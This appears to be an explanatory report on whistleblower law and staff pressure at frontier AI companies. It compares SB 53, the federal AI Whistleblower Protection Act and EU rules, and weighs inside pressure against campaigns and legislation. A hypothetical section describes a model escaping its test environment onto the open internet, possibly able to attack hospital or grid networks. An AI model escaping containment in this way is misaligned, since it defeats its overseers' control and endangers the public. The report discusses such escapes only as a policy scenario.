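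The bill provides double back pay but does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether lost unvested shares count as back pay. Engineers at Anthropic reported median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The employees with the most to lose may also be the most senior and best informed. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover equity explicitly and to add fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation.

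They would also:

- cover violations of state AI laws, since a report that a company had broken SB 53 would not by itself qualify under the federal bill
- presume that any penalty within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise
- let courts step in before a case ends, as SB 53 does
- ban contracts that discourage reporting, even if no court would enforce them
- protect some disclosures to the public

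Letting employees go directly to the public would be the biggest departure from current law, and Gitau and colleagues concede that it has no US precedent. They would allow it only if other channels had failed, if using those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment, or if the danger was serious and imminent. The protection would not cover classified information.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

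Congress does not appear to have enacted any AI-specific whistleblower law by early December 2026. By March, S. 1792 had not advanced beyond referral to a Senate committee, according to wtfvote.us' page tracking the bill, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons sought faster passage by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

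The House passed its version of the defence bill 216–212 in July. A 50–46 vote failed to bring the Senate's version to the floor, according to POGO, a government watchdog. As of 18 September, the Senate could still negotiate with the House using only its committee's text, in which case the negotiators would have to add the AI amendment themselves.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes a section called "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers" and another on the "federalization" of state laws on developing AI models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a law like this could add protection for some Californian staff while removing it for others.

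In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from the same draft. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the bill's main proposals as audits and transparency reports. None of the 22 terms defined in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) concerns whistleblowers or protected reports. This suggests that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower section, but a later section could supply its own definitions.

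The European Union already has a general law, the Whistleblower Directive, which member states had to adopt by December 2021. It protects workers, former workers and contractors who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. The EU's AI Act added breaches of the Act itself from 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025, so for about eight months people could report there without that specific protection. The directive covers dangers only when they involve a breach of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious containment failure is more likely to be a breach in Europe than in the United States. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, under the conditions that OpenAI describes to its European staff.

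### One containment failure, two employees

Suppose a model escapes its test environment at a Californian company and reaches the open internet. It does no harm, and the company has broken neither the law nor its own safety framework. Managers decide to repeat the test with the same safeguards. A safety evaluator, whose job is to assess such risks, and a researcher who trains the model both think repeating the test is dangerous.

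| Report | SB 53 | S. 1792, if Congress passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator tells a manager | Protected if the danger meets the catastrophic threshold | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| Evaluator tells a regulator | Same test, and the regulator must be the Attorney General or a federal authority | Same test as for a manager |
| Researcher tells a manager or a regulator | Probably not protected, because the job does not involve managing risk and the company has broken no law | Same protection as the evaluator |
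| Either tells a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected |

Whether SB 53 protects the evaluator depends on what the model could have done after escaping. If earlier tests showed that it could attack a hospital network or a power grid, the evaluator would have good reason to fear more than 50 deaths or injuries. The same escape by a weak model might not meet the law's standard.

Timing could matter more under S. 1792. An employee who tells a manager about the escape within minutes may have no "failure" to report, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond to the danger. The managers' decision to repeat the test makes the claim stronger. The bill separately protects reports of security lapses, which might cover either employee if the escape showed that someone could steal the model.

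The table covers employees who speak to a manager, an official or a journalist. Many safety researchers also deal with outside evaluators, but neither law lists evaluators among those who may receive a protected report. This matters in cases like that of Mikita Balesni, who said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside evaluators.

### The dismissal of January 2026

Employees may lose their jobs even if their reports meet every condition. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and gave the reason as "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she flatly denies.

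SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because concerns about children using a consumer product do not easily fit its definition of catastrophic risk. She might have had a case under S. 1792 if she could show a substantial and specific danger. The timing would then help her argue that her objections contributed to her dismissal, and the 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues want would help her more.

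OpenAI could still win by proving that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone. A court would ask when the colleague complained, who investigated, whether the people who decided knew of her objections, and how the company had treated similar complaints. The company holds most of that evidence. Senior staff also object to launches as part of their work, so some dismissals will follow an objection by coincidence. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove that her dismissal was retaliation. OpenAI would find it just as hard to convince the public that the dismissal wasn't retaliation, unless the company published the details of a confidential personnel complaint.

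## Inside pressure compared with outside campaigns and legislation

Whistleblower law can give a dismissed employee compensation or their old job, but it doesn't make the company fix the danger the employee reported. Someone still has to persuade or force the company to do that. Staff can apply pressure from inside, and legislators can pass a law. Outsiders can campaign through publicity, protest, or pressure on customers and investors.

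These are rough answers, and individual cases vary a lot:

| | Inside pressure | Outside campaign | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months | Weeks to months | Usually a year or more |
| Knowledge of the facts | Best, but uneven between employees | Mostly public information | Depends on what companies and insiders disclose |
| Does the result bind? | Rarely | Only if someone with legal power acts on it | Yes |
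| Does it reach rivals? | Seldom | Seldom, since most campaigns target one company | Yes, within the jurisdiction |
| How long does it last? | Until the company's leaders change their minds | Often until attention moves on | Until another law repeals or overrides it |
| Who bears the cost? | The employees, in pay and careers | Campaigners and their donors | Companies and taxpayers |

### The case for inside pressure

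The hope that staff can make frontier AI companies safer rests on four premises:

1. Staff see risks before outsiders do.
2. Companies depend on their staff enough to give way.
3. Enough staff will accept the personal cost.
4. A company can give way without losing to its rivals.

A demand that a company can easily meet, such as deleting a clause from a contract, can succeed even if the premise about rivals is false, but a demand to slow down probably needs all four premises to be true.

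### What staff can see

The best evidence on who exposes corporate misconduct comes from research on fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales, traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%. Employees exposed more frauds than any one of the professional groups whose job was to look for them, but other people still exposed most of the frauds. The study covers only frauds that came to light, and the same economists later estimated that about two-thirds never do.

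These figures apply only partly to AI. An accountant who finds a false invoice knows which rule it breaks. But a researcher who sees a model behave strangely may be looking at something new, and equally expert colleagues may disagree about how dangerous it is. On the other hand, outsiders can read a company's published accounts but may not know that an unreleased model exists.

Working at a company doesn't guarantee access either. An essay for engineers considering such jobs, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, doubts that insiders could reliably sound the alarm at a critical moment. Companies worry about leaks, so they will probably restrict the most important information to senior researchers as the stakes rise. An insider may also get only one chance to raise a public alarm, and the warning has to be clear enough for others to act on.

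Inside knowledge matters less once a danger is public. After Jacob Coxon resigned, security experts argued that the incidents already on record were enough to justify tighter oversight (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

### The power of staff: OpenAI in 2023 and Google in 2018

Within days of Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the letter.

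No staff action over safety has come close to this. The signatories had a definite demand, a credible threat and somewhere to go together. They also had a financial reason to sign, because the crisis endangered a planned employee share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A demand for caution would usually lower the value of those shares. The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 did not threaten to leave.

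Google's staff used their power against their employer's commercial interest in 2018. Google had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, in 2017. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

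Unlike most staff actions, the Maven protest made a specific demand, and Google plainly gave way to it. But Google gave up only one contract, worth little next to its other business, and the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. In February 2025 the company removed the promise about weapons from its principles, which it could do without anyone's permission because the promise was voluntary. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika defended the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI.

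Google had also become less tolerant of protest by then. In April 2024 it fired dozens of workers after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The two cases are not fully comparable, because sit-ins disrupt an office more than a petition does, but they suggest that scarce skills protect staff less when only a small minority protests.

### The price of speaking

In the fraud study, 82% of the employees who blew the whistle under their own names said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seemed to encourage reporting. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole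 gap. Neither California's SB 53 nor the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers such a reward.

Equity, by contrast, may discourage employees from blowing the whistle. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied stock options, which become more valuable as the share price rises. They compared companies accused of misreporting their finances with similar companies, and with the same companies in other years. Companies granted ordinary employees more options while they were misreporting, and those that granted more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation. This is only a correlation, since a company might grant more options for unrelated reasons, and the researchers could not observe what silent employees knew.

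The same incentive is probably stronger at frontier AI companies, where equity can make up half of an engineer's pay. A true and effective warning could cost the employee who gives it a fortune, even if the company never retaliates. But former staff also have better prospects than the typical fraud whistleblower. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, another essay on such careers, notes that people respect their opinions and that they generally find it easy to raise money for new companies. Many employees can therefore afford to leave, though they usually give up unvested equity and inside knowledge of what happens next.

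Anthropic is the AI company with the strongest reputation for safety. Shaya Zarkesh, an early employee who led a research infrastructure team there and left in about August 2026, wrote that not many people leave. Those who stay may have reasons other than money, since many of them believe that Anthropic does good.

### The problem of rivals

A company's leaders may agree with their critics and still refuse to slow down. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic team leader who publicly backed Coxon, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reported. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, described a legal obstacle in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Companies that agreed to hold back could be liable under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.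 A chief executive who gives in to staff therefore can't simply arrange with a rival for both companies to slow down.

The premise is sometimes true. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) credits Anthropic with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". The company delayed training its next frontier model, moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and let external evaluators work inside it. It is too early to tell how much ground Anthropic will lose by taking these steps, or how long it will keep them up if it loses a lot.

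OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text that companies usually keep secret. Zarkesh saw this as a conciliatory gesture, because rivals who agreed to slow down together would need some shared measure of progress. But Zarkesh also warned that OpenAI might prefer this measure because it suits the company's competitive position, and that perplexity loss is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do.

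The premise about rivals is the weakest of the four when a demand is expensive. Staff can win contract changes, better testing and perhaps a short pause from a single company, but a lasting slowdown requires something that also binds its competitors.

### Outside campaigns

Outsiders don't risk their jobs, but they have to rely mostly on what companies publish. One campaign focused on Google's disclosures about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about the risks of its frontier models. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, it labelled the model experimental and did not publish a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later, which critics said lacked detail.

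PauseAI, a group that wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI, gathered about 60 people at Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June to hold a mock trial of the company. In August it published an open letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, asking Google when it would publish safety reports and who had tested its models. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

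The protest could not have caused Google to publish the report, which had come out two months earlier. It may have influenced later releases, since Google published safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model in November 2025. But by then Google had also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires safety documentation. The campaign kept a broken promise in the news and got legislators to take it up, but it has not been shown to have changed Google's conduct.

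A campaign over OpenAI's structure achieved more. In late 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended its non-profit parent's control of the business. In April 2025 former employees, academics and charities wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to block the plan. Twelve former employees also filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. On 5 May OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control, citing discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. In October the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead, subject to conditions.

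The campaigners did not get everything they wanted, and Musk's lawsuit was a separate source of pressure. They had an advantage over PauseAI because they could appeal to two officials with legal power over the plan. Former employees also made the appeal more credible, because they could describe how OpenAI had used its non-profit mission to recruit them.

### From staff warnings to bills

AI company employees can give legislators the facts and campaigners the credible witnesses they need. A law could also bind rival companies, which those employees cannot influence. So far, this cooperation has produced many proposals, few of which have become law.

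California's SB 1047, an early attempt at AI safety legislation, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

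Newsom vetoed the bill, which the employees had supported, on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which kept whistleblower protections and required large developers to publish safety frameworks. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

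The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the federal bill most clearly linked to a staff letter. Its sponsors, one Democrat and one Republican, wrote that it "responds directly to Pacing the Frontier", according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to track how much AI research AI systems can do on their own. CAISI could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work they complete without human review.

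The bill would only help one government measure the pace of automated research, which is a modest part of the international effort the staff had requested. Measurement is a reasonable place to start, since nobody can enforce a limit on something they can't observe. The bill appears to have gone no further than its introduction in the House.

Campaigners have also used what staff revealed. On 16 September 2026, a week after Coxon's post spread, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate calling for a strong response to the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". Daniel Kokotajlo was among the signatories (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). They wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and no federal law that overrode stronger state laws. They mentioned whistleblower protection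 only as one of several further measures that deserved attention.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, but also an override of state AI laws. Companies were trying to shape the legislation too. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026) doubted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was better than no law, given how much state law it would have overridden.

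By 4 December there were three serious proposals in Congress, by the count of Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and the negotiators' bill was not among them. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would set binding safety standards and place government evaluators inside the companies.
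- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up a regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE draft comes closest to what the staff letter was about. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Congress has passed none of the three. Staff's contribution to them is also hard to judge, because Coxon's post and the hacking incidents reached legislators in the same few months. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the post spread so widely because the incidents had already worried people outside the industry.

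### Whether to stay or leave

Employees who think the AI industry is dangerous must decide where they can do the most good. On 8 October 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio addressed them in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that one company or country must win because only it can be trusted. He also said he had once played down the risks of his own research because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved.

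Bengio conceded that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources. He also has an interest in whether they leave, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI, and used the same article to recruit for it. His interest does not refute his argument, and LawZero partly meets the practical objection that researchers who leave need somewhere to go. Its work had just received more than $200 million in commitments from Canada and Germany.

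Zarkesh argued instead that staying affects a person's judgement. If employees believe that Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise on safety becomes easier to justify. They also have a reason to think badly of those rivals, because a more charitable view would weaken the case for their own work. Zarkesh fully noticed this kind of reasoning only after leaving. The letter asks staff to question these beliefs so that Anthropic can use its position to cooperate with other companies, but it does not ask everyone to resign.

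The staff who remain do not generally dispute the danger, and some, like Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was joining the company to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Someone will do that job regardless, and people who worry about catastrophe may do it better than others. Benton described a dilemma that many safety researchers feel. They risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people may take their place if they stop.

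Critics reply that safety-minded employees also help the company. The essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that companies can use safety work to look responsible, attract idealistic recruits and avoid stricter rules. This could be true even if every researcher is sincere and the research is good.

Much of the disagreement is about what would happen after a resignation, which depends on the job. A company can probably replace one of many engineers who make models more capable, so a single departure slows it very little, but that engineer also does little for safety by staying. A researcher who decides whether a model's safeguards are adequate gives up more influence over safety by leaving, provided that managers listen. If they regularly overrule the researcher, the argument for staying is much weaker.

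Employees also have more leverage when they act together. OpenAI's staff won in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to quit. Safety researchers who resign one at a time give up that leverage, and each departure leaves fewer people inside to object to the next decision. Benton chose a middle course by moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He gave up his influence as an employee for the freedom to publish what he finds, but he will still depend on the companies for access until a law requires them to grant it.
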